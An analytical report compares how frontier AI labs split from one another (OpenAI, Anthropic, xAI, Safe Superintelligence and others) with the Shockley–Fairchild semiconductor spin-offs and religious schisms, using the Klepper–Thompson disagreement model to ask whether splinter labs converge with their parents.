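# AI lab splits compared with semiconductor spin-offs and religious schisms

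## The lab splits, the two comparisons and what would count as convergence

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains, or has set itself up to train, AI models among the most capable of their time. Several of these labs began as a break with an earlier one. OpenAI started in 2015 as a rival to Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind the year before. Seven people later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, and other OpenAI staff have since founded their own labs. Writers on the industry often compare these departures with two older kinds of break. In 1957 eight engineers left Shockley Semiconductor to start Fairchild Semiconductor, and Fairchild employees later started much of Silicon Valley's chip industry. For centuries, religious groups have also left churches they thought too lax or too worldly and set up stricter ones.

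Someone who compares Anthropic to a chip spin-off will expect it to end up much like OpenAI, while someone who compares it to a religious sect will expect it to remain distinct. To judge which comparison better predicts whether the newer labs will come to resemble the older ones, we first need to check whether chip firms and churches behave as their reputations suggest.

In this report, a splinter lab is an AI lab whose founders left an earlier lab or started the new one expressly to correct an earlier one. Its parent is the organization they left or, if few of them came from there, the one they defined themselves against.

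### The lineage

The first four rows below follow R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga*, a trade-press timeline that runs to May 2026. The reason given for Safe Superintelligence comes from its founding statement, quoted in Tsai's *Safe Superintelligence Inc* (2024).

| Lab | Founded | Parent | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | September 2010 | None | To "solve intelligence" |
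| OpenAI | December 2015 | DeepMind and its owner, Google | To act as a counterweight to Google |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | To build safety into the models from the start |
| xAI | March 2023 | OpenAI | Elon Musk said that he had lost trust in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | To pursue "one goal and one product", away from short-term commercial pressure |
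| Thinking Machines | 2025 | OpenAI | To take up work that its founders thought neglected |

The reasons in the last column are somewhat suspect because founders gave several of them years later, when they had a competitor to criticize or a case to win. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and is now suing it, testified that a quarrel over AI risk with Google's co-founder Larry Page helped motivate OpenAI's founding. He incorporated xAI in the same month that he signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. Anthropic's founders cite safety, but Mint's *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, an account of their break with OpenAI, adds disputes over power and credit.

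The motives of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, are even harder to interpret. In the farewell message that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as people across most tasks) that was "both safe and beneficial". About a month later he announced Safe Superintelligence, whose founding statement reads like a criticism of OpenAI. The evidence is vaguest for Thinking Machines, the lab of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. It is a general remark in Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) that many of the breakaway firms were taking up areas they felt others had neglected, "from AI safety to human centricity to real-world understanding", which describes a research agenda more than a grievance.

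### Who has drawn the comparisons

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, compared OpenAI with Fairchild in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman and Microsoft had announced that it would hire him. In *Not much is changing, a lot is changing*, published in One Useful Thing, Mollick retold the story of Shockley's eight engineers and wrote that AI had already had two "Fairchild moments". One was the departure from Google of the researchers behind the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was the series of early fights at OpenAI that led to Anthropic. He predicted an exodus from OpenAI "at the level of Fairchild and PayPal".

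Mollick's premise proved wrong, because Altman never went to Microsoft. By R&D World's count, 738 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back at OpenAI within days. People still left to start companies. *The OpenAI mafia* (Rollet and Davis, 2026) lists 18 start-ups with OpenAI alumni among their founders, and the list is only a selection. Mollick was therefore broadly right that there would be many new firms, though the reason he gave did not apply. He expected them "to compete with the existing AI labs, and to pursue new ideas", which leaves open whether they would resemble OpenAI.

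In June 2024, the week Sutskever announced his new lab, Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine joked that OpenAI had set out to build AGI safely and free of outside commercial pressure, and now "every once in a while it shoots out a new AI firm" that means to do the same, free of the commercial pressure at OpenAI (quoted in Willison 2024). Nielsen's *How AI Labs Proliferate* has a cartoon version in which fourteen labs exist, somebody decides that none of them can be trusted with superintelligence, and soon there are fifteen. Both jokes are about founders who repeat one another's promises, and both suggest without stating that the newest lab will break its promise too. *AI Priesthood vs AI Pluralism*, a personal essay by ashioyajotham, states it directly. It argues that OpenAI began as a corrective to DeepMind, then gathered capital and influence and came to believe that it should be the guardian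 of the technology, and that every later corrective faces the same temptation. Unlike the jokes, the essay offers a mechanism, but its evidence is one lab's history.

The religious vocabulary is more common and looser. *Hot take*, a forum post from the period when Sutskever and other safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, complained that the AI safety movement was "way too sectarian". It counted Anthropic's founding among a series of purist walkouts and argued that people who leave a powerful lab on principle give up their influence over it. It predicted that Anthropic would "lose relevance", since it would probably never have the computing power of OpenAI or DeepMind, and investors then valued it at about a fifth of OpenAI. That prediction now looks wrong. By May 2026 Anthropic had moved ahead of OpenAI in valuation, according to The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival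 OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation*, and had leased a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips from Musk's SpaceX. The post also doubted that Anthropic's founders would keep their commitments when it mattered, and expected them to find reasons not to. This second prediction fits poorly with the first, because a purist group that argues itself out of its principles starts to resemble the other labs.

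A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, called Anthropic "a monastery" and said it loves and worships its AI model, Claude. Zvi collected the post and the replies in *What is Anthropic?*. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that roon's examples were not evidence of worship, and a colleague pointed out that "monasteries don't staff a department to catch god lying". Roon conceded some poetic licence, but two outside AI safety researchers thought the description fairly accurate. The description is thin evidence, because it is a competitor's impression and roon added that the same was partly true of OpenAI. The technology blogger John Gruber also described Anthropic as a religious organization full of true believers, but then wondered whether every successful company has a faith of some kind, with Apple's in design and Microsoft's in market share. If so, the description doesn't distinguish Anthropic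 from other successful companies.

Newspapers use the vocabulary too. Mint writes of a "schism" between the two companies, and Murgia, in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, of a "deep schism". In both articles the word means little more than a bitter falling-out. In October 2026 Altman said he was "very uncomfortable" with people who ascribe "religious force" to AI models. NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic* took this as a jab at Anthropic, which had been consulting clergy and philosophers about Claude's moral training. Berkowitz (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman*, reported it as part of a wider turn to spirituality in the safety debate. Altman was talking about how people treat the models, not about how labs split or what becomes of them afterwards.

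Most of these comparisons are made in passing, and the clearest forecast came from people who used neither. Kanetkar (2024), in *AI labs are fragmenting because of ego clashes and commercial pressures*, interviewed investors and executives about why researchers were leaving the big labs. Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture firm Air Street Capital, described researchers who rise to senior posts, find that the lab won't prioritize their projects, and leave. Noel Hurley, the head of a small AI company, expected a "yo-yo effect" in which the new labs would scatter and then end up inside two or three large entities, except for those that retreated to a niche. Events could prove this forecast wrong. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 fits it, but Anthropic, which has filed to go public, so far does not.

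### Spin-offs, schisms, sects and churches

Some of the confusion comes from the term "spin-off", which here means a firm that former employees of another firm in the same industry founded and that the parent does not own. Fairchild and Anthropic both fit this definition. The "PayPal mafia", with which both Mollick and The Indian Express compare OpenAI's alumni, mostly does not. Its members went on to found or fund YouTube, LinkedIn, Tesla and SpaceX, which are in such different businesses from PayPal that it makes little sense to ask whether they have converged with it. Several OpenAI offshoots also fall outside the definition. Periodic Labs applies AI to science, and Worktrace AI, which automates office work, has taken money from two of OpenAI's serving executives, according to Axios. OpenAI itself is harder to classify because its founders did not come from DeepMind as a group, but it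 counts as a splinter lab because they set it up as a corrective to DeepMind.

A schism is the division of a religious body in which part of it forms a separate organization. Sociologists use "sect" and "church" as neutral terms for a religious group's relationship with the society around it: a sect is in high tension with that society, and a church is at ease with it. A schism can produce a group as much at ease with society as the one it left, and a sect can form without a schism. The forum post uses "sectarian" differently, to mean unwilling to compromise with allies. Roon's monastery is even further from these meanings, since monks ordinarily stay in their church and live by a stricter rule there.

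In the everyday reading of the two comparisons, chip spin-offs become ordinary competitors of the firms they came from, while sects keep apart from the churches they left. Both are historical claims that could be false. Some chip firms may have kept a distinct way of working for decades, and there is an old argument in sociology that strict movements soften as they grow. If that argument is right, the religious comparison also predicts that a new lab will come to resemble the one it left, though through a different process and perhaps at a different speed. A lab could also be both a spin-off in its origins and sect-like in its conduct, since "spin-off" refers to where the founders used to work and "sect" to how a group relates to the world.

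### Four dimensions of convergence

Here, a splinter converges with its parent when the difference between them on a stated dimension shrinks between two stated dates. Saying only that they "resemble" each other is too vague to settle these questions. Most of the arguments concern four dimensions.

The first is technology and products, which covers what a lab trains, what it sells and to whom, and whether outsiders may download its models. The second is ownership and funding, which covers the lab's legal form, who can dismiss the chief executive, and whose money pays for the computers. The third is safety commitments, meaning a lab's written promises and its record of keeping them. The main document is usually a safety framework, the lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. The fourth, staff and culture, is the hardest to measure.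 It includes where recruits come from, where leavers go, and what people inside believe they are there to do. Staff moves can at least be traced. For example, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to Thinking Machines six months later.

An invented case shows why the dimensions have to be kept separate. Suppose ten people leave a lab named Alder to found Birch. In the first year, Alder sells a chatbot to businesses, while Birch sells nothing, lives on grants and publishes research. Both test every model for help with biological weapons before release. Five years later, Birch sells a chatbot to the same businesses at nearly the same price. Alder has begun to release models first and test them later, and Birch has given an outside panel the power to block a release. The two labs have converged on products and diverged on safety commitments, so whether Birch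 has become like Alder depends on which dimension is compared.

The definition also excludes some evidence that might look like convergence. Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, so a similarity between the two labs' technology in 2021 was inherited, and only later changes could count as convergence. A change by one side proves little unless we know where the other stood before and after it. Murgia reports that in 2026 Anthropic pulled back from a pledge to halt or withhold models if it could not guarantee proper safety measures in advance, citing pressure from competitors. This brought it closer to OpenAI only if OpenAI had been promising less and had not loosened its own rules by as much in the meantime.

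The parent may also move towards the splinter. The Indian Express describes OpenAI, long stronger than Anthropic with consumers, as turning towards business customers, the market in which Anthropic grew fastest. This would count as convergence on the first dimension, but it would poorly support the idea that splinters drift back towards their parents. Sometimes both sides move under the same pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic filed for stock-market listings one week apart, and the cost of computing may explain that better than anything in the history of chip firms or churches.

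Hostility between the leaders doesn't show whether the labs have converged. Mint reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. An executive might say that about a company very different from his own or about one competing for the same customers.

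## Shockley to Fairchild, 1957: when a disagreement makes employees leave

William Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for inventing the transistor, the electronic switch that was replacing the vacuum tube. By then he had left Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, where his career had stalled. In September 1955 he agreed with Arnold Beckman, who ran a maker of scientific instruments, to start Shockley Semiconductor Laboratory as a division of Beckman's company. The first project they agreed on was "automatic means for production of diffused-base transistors" (quoted in Laws, 2016, *Beckman, Shockley and the 60th Anniversary of the Birth of Silicon Valley*). Shockley planned to make these transistors from silicon by diffusion, which involves heating a thin slice of silicon in a furnace with a trace of another element that soaks into the surface and changes how it conducts.

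None of the Bell Labs colleagues Shockley invited would join him, so he hired young people from elsewhere. Eight of them later left together. Robert Noyce, from the electronics firm Philco, was about the only one of the eight with much semiconductor experience. Gordon Moore was a chemist, Jean Hoerni and Jay Last were physicists, and Sheldon Roberts was a metallurgist. Julius Blank, Victor Grinich and Eugene Kleiner were engineers. Six of the eight had doctorates and only one was over 30, according to a newspaper history by Leslie Berlin in the archive of the Computer History Museum (2017).

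### The quarrel

In *The Accidental Entrepreneur*, Moore recalled Shockley as a superb physicist with "peculiar ideas for motivating people". Shockley once made a group of PhDs operate a production line, for a product still in early development, to find out whether they suited the business. He ran a secret project and told everyone outside it only that it might matter as much as the transistor. When some of the staff said they wanted to publish papers, he worked out a theory overnight and told them to flesh it out and put their names on it. After a minor problem at the company, he decided the entire staff would take lie-detector tests.

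Shockley also switched the product from the transistor to the four-layer diode, which stays off until the voltage across it reaches a set level. He had conceived it at Bell Labs for telephone switching, according to the Computer History Museum's *1956*. Michael Riordan's history in The Electrochemical Society Interface (2007) explains why it was so hard to make. Workers had to polish the two faces of a silicon wafer exactly parallel and then diffuse impurities in from both sides at once, and small errors changed the voltage at which the device switched. Noyce, Moore and others wanted to start with the simpler three-layer transistor, get it to market and come back to the diode later. The two sides therefore agreed about silicon and diffusion but disagreed about what a young company should attempt first.

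In May 1957 Beckman came to discuss the laboratory's problems and asked Shockley to control expenses. Shockley walked out, shouting that he could take his group and find support elsewhere. Members of the group then went to Beckman behind Shockley's back. Over a series of dinners they tried to arrange a position for Shockley, perhaps a professorship at Stanford, that would let him advise them without managing them. Beckman decided that he couldn't do this to a Nobel laureate and told them that Shockley was in charge. They resigned on 18 September. Beckman warned them that people would regard their new company as "a shameful act". The label "traitorous eight" came later. Last (2007) said in *Oral History of Jay Last* that he first heard it at least ten or fifteen years afterwards and that a newspaperman had made it up.

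It is hard to say how much of the split was about transistors and how much about Shockley. The group wanted to keep him as an adviser, which suggests that his management was the more urgent grievance. But that arrangement would also have let them choose the product, so it doesn't show which cause mattered more. Most of the testimony comes from the founders decades later, when Fairchild's success had made the transistor look like the obvious choice. Riordan, who used Shockley's notebooks, wrote that we can only guess why Shockley lost interest in the transistor.

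### What the eight kept and what they changed

Kleiner first wrote to Hayden Stone, a New York investment bank, to ask whether some employer might hire the whole group. Two bankers there, Arthur Rock and Bud Coyle, told them to start their own firm instead. More than 30 companies refused to back it. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, a maker of aerial cameras on Long Island, finally agreed to lend $1.38 million over 18 months. In return it controlled the new firm through a voting trust and received an option to buy all the stock for $3 million. Each of the eight put in $500, about a month's salary.

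The eight took their technology with them. In *Gordon E. Moore and Jay T. Last* (2006), Last said of the first weeks that the choice of diffusion was "pretty much assumed". Shockley had also passed around an unpublished Bell Labs paper on using a silicon oxide layer as a stencil during diffusion, which gave the eight a head start on most competitors. Laws describes Fairchild Semiconductor as founded on Shockley's original plan, which he had abandoned. Thompson and Chen argue in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spin-offs begin this way, when employees leave to carry on with an old idea that the parent is dropping.

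The biggest technical change was photolithography, which uses light to print patterns on silicon and let Fairchild make many transistors on a wafer at once. Bell Labs had tried the light-sensitive coatings it needs and given up on them. Working habits changed more than the technology did. Shockley had kept people apart, while the eight met every Monday to go through their problems and had, in Last's words, "no real boss". They soon concluded that none of them knew how to run a company, so they hired a general manager, Ed Baldwin, from Hughes, a large diode maker. He taught them to separate manufacturing from development and to write down every process, then left to start a rival.

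Fairchild's founders had a product ten months after moving into an empty building without power. Their first sale was 100 transistors to IBM at $150 each. Fairchild sold more than $500,000 worth in 1958 and ended the year in profit. Shockley's remaining staff, about a mile away, were still struggling to make four-layer diodes. His laboratory never mass-produced a silicon transistor and found few buyers for the diode, according to IEEE Region 8 Today. Beckman sold the laboratory to the Clevite Corporation at a substantial loss in 1960. Shockley became a professor at Stanford, as his staff had once proposed. The telephone company ITT bought Clevite in 1965, and the Palo Alto plant closed in 1969, according to Electronic Design's *Clevite Corp Acquires Shockley Transistor Corp*.

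The two firms' products never converged, because Shockley's did not last long enough as a serious competitor, but the firms did end up with similar owners. The eight had been employees of a division owned by an instrument maker. In 1957 they became shareholders in their own company, but Fairchild Camera and Instrument later exercised its option to buy it, and they were again working for a distant instrument maker. The terms of the original loan were enough to cause this, regardless of what the founders believed about transistors or management.

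### A model of leaving

The economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson used Fairchild, along with spin-offs in the car and laser industries, to argue that many such firms begin with a strategic disagreement, a dispute among a firm's decision makers about which course will succeed. Two other theories fit Fairchild less well. In one, an employee keeps a discovery secret and leaves to exploit it, but Shockley knew what his staff wanted to make. In the other, employees learn the trade from a good employer and then practise it on their own. The eight did learn from Shockley, but Klepper and Thompson (2005) objected in *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* that this theory predicts copies of the parent firm, whereas founders commonly pursue ideas the parent has rejected.

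Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, a working paper that a journal published in 2010, set out a model of how such a disagreement leads somebody to leave. A firm has to choose a strategy, which the model treats as a single number, x. There is a best strategy, θ, that nobody knows. The value of the firm is

v = A − (x − θ)²

where A is what the firm would be worth if it got the strategy exactly right. An error in either direction costs money, and an error twice as large costs four times as much.

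The managers all start with the same guess about θ. In each period, every manager receives a signal, such as a test result or a customer's reaction, that equals θ plus some random error. The managers tell one another what they have learned, and each forms an estimate of θ and would choose that estimate as the firm's strategy. The firm can follow only one strategy, so it adopts a weighted average of their estimates, giving more weight to managers with more influence. A manager whose estimate differs from the firm's strategy by Δ believes the firm is worth Δ² less than it could be. If founding a new firm costs k, the manager leaves as soon as Δ² is at least k.

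Suppose five managers have equal influence. Four favour a strategy of 4 and one favours 10, so the firm chooses the average, 5.2. The dissident is 4.8 away from it, a squared gap of 23.04, and she leaves if k, the cost of founding a firm, is 23.04 or less. The others are each 1.2 away, a squared gap of 1.44, so they stay unless k is 1.44 or less. Influence matters as well as opinion. If the dissident's weight falls from a fifth to a tenth and the others share the rest, the firm chooses 4.6 and her squared gap rises to 29.16. If k is 25, this change makes her leave even though all five managers still favour the same strategies.

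In 1957, Beckman confirmed that Shockley was in charge, which left the group with almost no weight in the choice of product. The bankers then lowered k by finding someone else to fund the new firm. The same rule applies here even though, unlike in the example, the dissenters were a large part of the senior staff and the boss had the influence.

### Why talking doesn't settle it

This account is puzzling because managers who talk to one another, as these do, ought to end up with one view. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing, and later work extended the result to people who keep telling each other their estimates. If a colleague with evidence as good as mine arrives at a different number, we should each move towards the other's number.

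In Klepper and Thompson's solution, one manager has better information and the others don't recognize it. In an example with the same five managers, their starting guess is too vague to count for much. The dissident's signals so far have averaged 20, everyone else's have averaged 0, and all five know these figures. The other four treat each person's evidence as equally reliable and arrive at 4. The dissident knows that her signals are more precise, with a quarter of the error variance of anyone else's, so she gives her own evidence half of the total weight and each colleague's an eighth, and arrives at 10. They disagree only about how reliable her evidence is.

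For five managers, equations 2 and 3 of the paper amount to this:

Colleagues' estimate = b × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

Dissident's estimate = b × [s₅ + (1 − α)(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)] / [1 + 4(1 − α)]

Here s₁ to s₅ are the averages of the signals each manager has received, and s₅ is the dissident's. α, between 0 and 1, measures how much better her information is, and was 0.75 in the example. The factor b pulls both estimates towards the model's starting guess of zero, and rises towards 1 as signals come in.

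Klepper and Thompson's model fits Shockley's laboratory only in part. They had in mind decision makers whose limited backgrounds keep them from judging a new idea, but Shockley understood semiconductors better than anyone who worked for him. Jay Last thought Shockley had "no business sense at all", so the staff may have been the better judges of what they could make and sell, but nobody could have proved that in the summer of 1957. The model is a poor guide to who is right during a quarrel because it assumes that the dissident knows more. Klepper and Thompson admit that the superior performance of spin-offs is "virtually built into the model".

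### Whether the disagreement lasts

Klepper and Thompson wanted to explain why and when people leave, and their model ends at the departure. The following argument about convergence is an inference from their two equations that they do not make themselves. As evidence accumulates, b approaches 1 and every manager's average signal approaches θ. Each equation then gives a weighted average of numbers close to θ, so both estimates approach θ, and it no longer matters much whose evidence gets more weight. This holds even if the two sides stop talking after the split, provided that each keeps receiving evidence about the same target.

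Suppose the best strategy in the example is 12, and that some years later the dissident's signals average 12 and everybody else's average 11. Her estimate has now moved from 10 to 11.5 and her colleagues' from 4 to 11.2, so the gap between them has shrunk from 6 to 0.3. If founders of spin-offs usually have better information, as the model assumes, most of the convergence should come from the parent. Klepper and Thompson also expect parents to imitate successful spin-offs, which would speed up the convergence.

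None of this would reunite the firms, which would remain two companies doing much the same thing. The managers begin with one shared guess, so their disagreement typically grows as the first signals arrive and shrinks later. This is how Klepper and Thompson explain why firms are most likely to produce spin-offs in middle age. Their model leaves out any value in waiting. A manager who expected the disagreement to shrink might stay for another year, so people in the model probably leave too readily.

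Evidence settled one technical disagreement at Fairchild. The accepted view, especially at Bell Labs, was that the oxide layer on a finished transistor was dirty and had to be removed. In December 1957, Hoerni wrote in his notebook that it should stay on as protection. For more than a year, the firm lacked the techniques to test his idea. Meanwhile, the transistors it was selling had exposed parts, and tapping the can with a pencil eraser often made one fail. In March 1959, Hoerni built a version with the oxide left on, and it worked far better. Within months, Moore and Noyce decided to switch the production lines to his design.

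Shockley, by contrast, did not change his mind. By the end of 1958 he could see that a firm down the road was selling silicon transistors at a profit, but he kept working on the diode until Beckman sold the laboratory. He may have been slow to learn. But Last thought that Shockley "wanted to invent something new", and if that was what he cared about, he and his former staff were not looking for the same θ. He could learn from sales how much money the diode was losing, but not how much that should matter to him. When people disagree about what a firm is for, each has a different best strategy, and more evidence only moves each of them closer to their own. It may even widen the gap if they had agreed to a compromise before either knew how much they were giving up.

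Some factual disputes last just as long because no result can settle them. Two engineers might disagree about an expensive precaution because one expects the fault it prevents once in a thousand years and the other once in fifty. Ten years without the fault would hardly change either opinion. In the equations, this corresponds to signals so noisy that b stays close to zero and everyone remains near the starting guess. Klepper and Thompson give all their managers the same starting guess, so such a firm would have no quarrel in their model. They note that other economists let people start from different beliefs, and with signals this noisy, those differences would persist.

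The two firms may also serve different customers. According to Last, Bell Labs had the basic ideas behind Fairchild's inventions but did not get to them first because it was designing mainly for the telephone system, while Fairchild's military buyers needed small devices that could stand heat. Klepper and Thompson say that firms in their model need not face the same target. If the best strategy is 4 for the parent's customers and 10 for the spin-off's, the firms' strategies will stay 6 apart even with perfect information. The target can also move, although Klepper and Thompson hold it fixed in their main analysis, which they call "surely a limiting feature of the model". In an industry where the best strategy keeps changing, old evidence loses its value, and two firms that had nearly come to agree may start to disagree again.

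## Fairchild to Intel, AMD and National: what spin-offs keep and what they change

Fairchild soon produced spin-offs of its own. Klepper and Thompson count 24 by 1986, more than from any other chip firm in Silicon Valley. Two of the 24, National Semiconductor and Intel, ranked next, with nine and six spin-offs. Shockley's laboratory collapsed too early to show whether a spin-off and its parent grow alike. Fairchild offers a better test because it stayed in business for thirty years alongside several of its spin-offs.

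The figure of 24 depends partly on how one assigns parent firms. Klepper (2007), in *Silicon Valley*, defined a firm's parent as the last employer of the founder listed first in an industry genealogy. Under this rule Intersil does not count as a Fairchild spin-off, because the man who started it, one of Fairchild's eight founders, had founded two other chip firms in between. National does count, although it had existed in Connecticut since 1959. By 1967 it was floundering, and it hired Charles Sporck, Fairchild's head of manufacturing, who rebuilt it in Silicon Valley. Sporck took over an existing firm, but Klepper treats the result as a new one, which he says is the general practice.

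### Six departures

Klepper and Thompson list the leading chip spin-offs in Silicon Valley up to 1986. These six came from Fairchild.

| Firm | Year | Who left | Why | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amelco | 1961 | A Fairchild founder and others | Disagreement over integrated circuits | Teledyne |
| Signetics | 1961 | Researchers on integrated circuits | Disagreement over integrated circuits | Investment banks |
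| National | 1967 | The head of production | Stock options and conflict with a distant owner | National itself |
| Intel | 1968 | Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore | Conflict with the owner and technical frustration | Venture capital |
| AMD | 1969 | The head of marketing | Conflict after an outside chief executive arrived | Very little capital |
| LSI Logic | 1980 | The chief executive | Conflict after an outside firm bought Fairchild | Venture capital |

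In 1959 Noyce worked out how to make an integrated circuit, which combines several transistors and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. Moore, who ran research at Fairchild, did not see how far the idea could go, and in 1961 two groups left to pursue it. By 1968 Moore was frustrated too, because Fairchild was failing to turn its new work into products, and he and Noyce left to found Intel.

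The other three departures had less to do with chips. Sporck thought his stock options were meagre, although the Computer History Museum credits Fairchild with granting options early, and he felt that the parent company on Long Island did not recognize his work. Jerry Sanders, who founded AMD, had clashed with Lester Hogan, whom Fairchild had hired from Motorola to turn the business round. Wilfred Corrigan left to found LSI Logic because he disagreed with the direction of Fairchild's new owner, the French conglomerate Schlumberger.

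Only two of the six began as a straightforward quarrel about technology, and Intel had mixed causes. Unlike founders who leave over technology, those who leave over stock options or a new boss have no reason to build something different, so they will probably keep the old firm's methods and change who owns and runs the company.

### What Intel changed

Fairchild's circuits used bipolar transistors, in which a small current controls a larger one. Intel bet on metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistors, in which a voltage on an insulated electrode controls the current. MOS transistors were slower but used less space and power, which suited memory chips. *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences in the Early History* (Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, 2000) argues that Fairchild had committed itself too heavily to bipolar circuits to switch. Noyce, Moore and their colleague Andrew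 Grove found it easier to start a new company than to change Fairchild.

Intel's founders also changed how research worked by banning any that did not take place on the factory floor. In Fairchild's early years, the same teams had handled both research and production for each step of the manufacturing process. As the firm grew, it built factories in places far from the laboratory where labour was cheaper and easier to find, and the laboratory became more centralized. By the mid-1960s, the laboratory was still producing excellent research, but new products were reaching the market late.

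Intel's arrangement was a sharp break from Fairchild's in 1968 but close to Fairchild's in 1959, because Noyce and Moore were returning to what had worked for them before. Any comparison between a spin-off and its parent therefore needs to specify the year, since a spin-off can look rebellious simply because the parent changed while the founders kept their old approach.

Intel's founders changed the technology and the organization chart in 1968, but they apparently kept the preference for results over theory that they had at Fairchild. Under Noyce's "theory of least knowledge" at Fairchild, researchers facing a problem first tried an educated guess and did more research only if it failed. A rule that keeps researchers next to the production line fits that approach well, since they can test a guess fastest there.

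### Fifteen years later

By the mid-1980s, Fairchild's three most famous spin-offs had still not converged with it. Klepper's sales figures show Intel, and to a lesser degree AMD, gaining market share in the 1980s while National maintained its share. Fairchild, which had lost many employees to new firms, declined. It had sold 13% of the semiconductors on the open market in 1966 and about 30% of the integrated circuits. National bought it in 1987.

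Intel, AMD and National also differed from Fairchild in ownership. They stayed independent, while Fairchild went from one outside owner to another. All three had founders who had seen the harm a distant owner could do, but success probably helped just as much, because a fast-growing firm doesn't need to sell itself.

The three companies' products moved in several directions. Intel gave up its main memory business in 1985 to concentrate on microprocessors. National had a whole division for linear circuits, which handle continuous signals such as sound rather than digital ones. AMD built much of its early business on second-sourcing, which means making chips that another firm has designed. Many customers wouldn't design a chip into a product unless a second firm could supply it. Under a 1982 agreement, AMD made the family of Intel-designed microprocessors that IBM had chosen for its personal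 computer. Intel and AMD came to sell some of the same products because of a contract that suited a large customer, not because both companies came from Fairchild.

The spin-offs did come to resemble Fairchild in how they lost people. Personal tensions at Intel led a senior engineer to found Zilog in 1974. The head of National's linear division left in 1981 to found Linear Technology, because he and the company disagreed about what linear circuits could do. A year later an AMD division manager founded Cypress over a similar disagreement about CMOS, a low-power form of MOS. National and AMD had each been going for about fourteen years, and their managers were now in the position Fairchild's had been in when disagreements there led to Amelco and Signetics. But studies of other industries show that a firm of that age is likely to lose people anyway, whichever company it came from.

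### Resemblance without a common parent

Intel, AMD and National all relied on the planar process, Hoerni's method of leaving the oxide layer on the finished transistor. According to Klepper, every semiconductor producer eventually adopted the process, so sharing it with Fairchild hardly distinguishes these spin-offs from other companies. To call a trait inherited, one needs to show that a parent and its spin-offs share it more than unrelated rivals do.

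A single manager could carry an idea about organization between firms without anyone founding a company. Motorola is a useful comparison because it was not a spin-off of Fairchild. It started in radios and came to semiconductors through its own equipment business. According to Holbrook and colleagues, it hired individuals and whole teams from Bell Labs, Western Electric and other firms, and bought a licence from RCA. In 1958 it hired Hogan, then a physics professor at Harvard, to run its semiconductor division. Hogan put research and production under the same managers for each group of products, which made Motorola more like early Fairchild. Fairchild lost its similar arrangement as it expanded in the 1960s, and by the time it hired Hogan away from Motorola, it was behind in several new technologies.

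Ideas also spread in other ways. Between January 1960 and November 1966, progress reports from Fairchild's laboratory mentioned 71 firms that had given it information or received information from it. Kurt Lehovec of Sprague Electric, a component maker in the East, patented a way to keep neighbouring transistors electrically isolated, and every maker of integrated circuits on a single piece of silicon used his patent. Sprague licensed it widely while struggling to make such circuits itself.

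Two firms can also reach roughly the same invention and then diverge. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit before Noyce did, by a different route and with no help from Fairchild. The firms soon diverged again, even in how they packaged the finished chips, because they were building on different manufacturing methods. They would have looked as if they were converging in 1959 and diverging a few years later.

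California law made it easier for people to take what they knew to a competitor. A state statute from 1872 voids most contracts that stop someone from practising a trade, so employers there generally cannot enforce non-compete clauses, in which an employee promises not to join or start a rival. Such clauses can affect how similar a spin-off is to its parent, as well as how many spin-offs there are. An engineer bound by one may have to choose a different product to avoid a lawsuit, while in California she could start work on the same product immediately, provided she respected her old employer's patents and trade secrets.

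It is hard to say how much the law mattered. Klepper traced the backgrounds of 92 chip firms and found that 53 of the 56 in Silicon Valley were spin-offs, compared with 15 of the 36 elsewhere. The difference fits the legal explanation, but Silicon Valley also had Fairchild. Klepper also found a very similar wave of spin-offs among Detroit's early car makers. Employees outside California could also leave to compete directly with their old firms. Eight Motorola employees joined MOS Technology, a calculator-chip maker in Pennsylvania, to develop a cheaper alternative to Motorola's first microprocessor.

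### Five regularities about spin-offs

Economists have studied spin-offs in many industries besides chips, and in a good number of those industries, spin-offs make up more than a fifth of all entrants. Klepper and Thompson drew five regularities from this research. Performance here refers to measures such as how long a firm lasted, its largest market share, its product range or the quality of its technology.

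| Regularity | Industries where it holds | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's rate of spin-offs rises until about age 14 and then falls | Cars, lasers, semiconductors, law firms | Disk drives, tires |
| The rate rises around a takeover or a change of chief executive | Takeovers by outsiders: cars, biotechnology, lasers, semiconductors | Takeovers within the industry show no such rise in biotechnology or semiconductors |
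| Better firms produce more spin-offs | Cars, tires, semiconductors, disk drives, lasers | The pattern disappears within single types of laser |
| Better firms produce better spin-offs | Cars, tires, semiconductors, disk drives, law firms | Lasers, and one study of disk drives |
| Spin-offs do better than other new firms | Cars, disk drives, lasers, medical devices, tires, wine | None reported |

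These regularities concern which firms produce spin-offs, when they do so and how well the new firms perform, but not whether a spin-off resembles its parent. Fairchild fits several of them. It was a leading firm, and it lost Sanders after an outsider took charge and Corrigan after a takeover. But no one could have predicted from this whether AMD would make the same chips.

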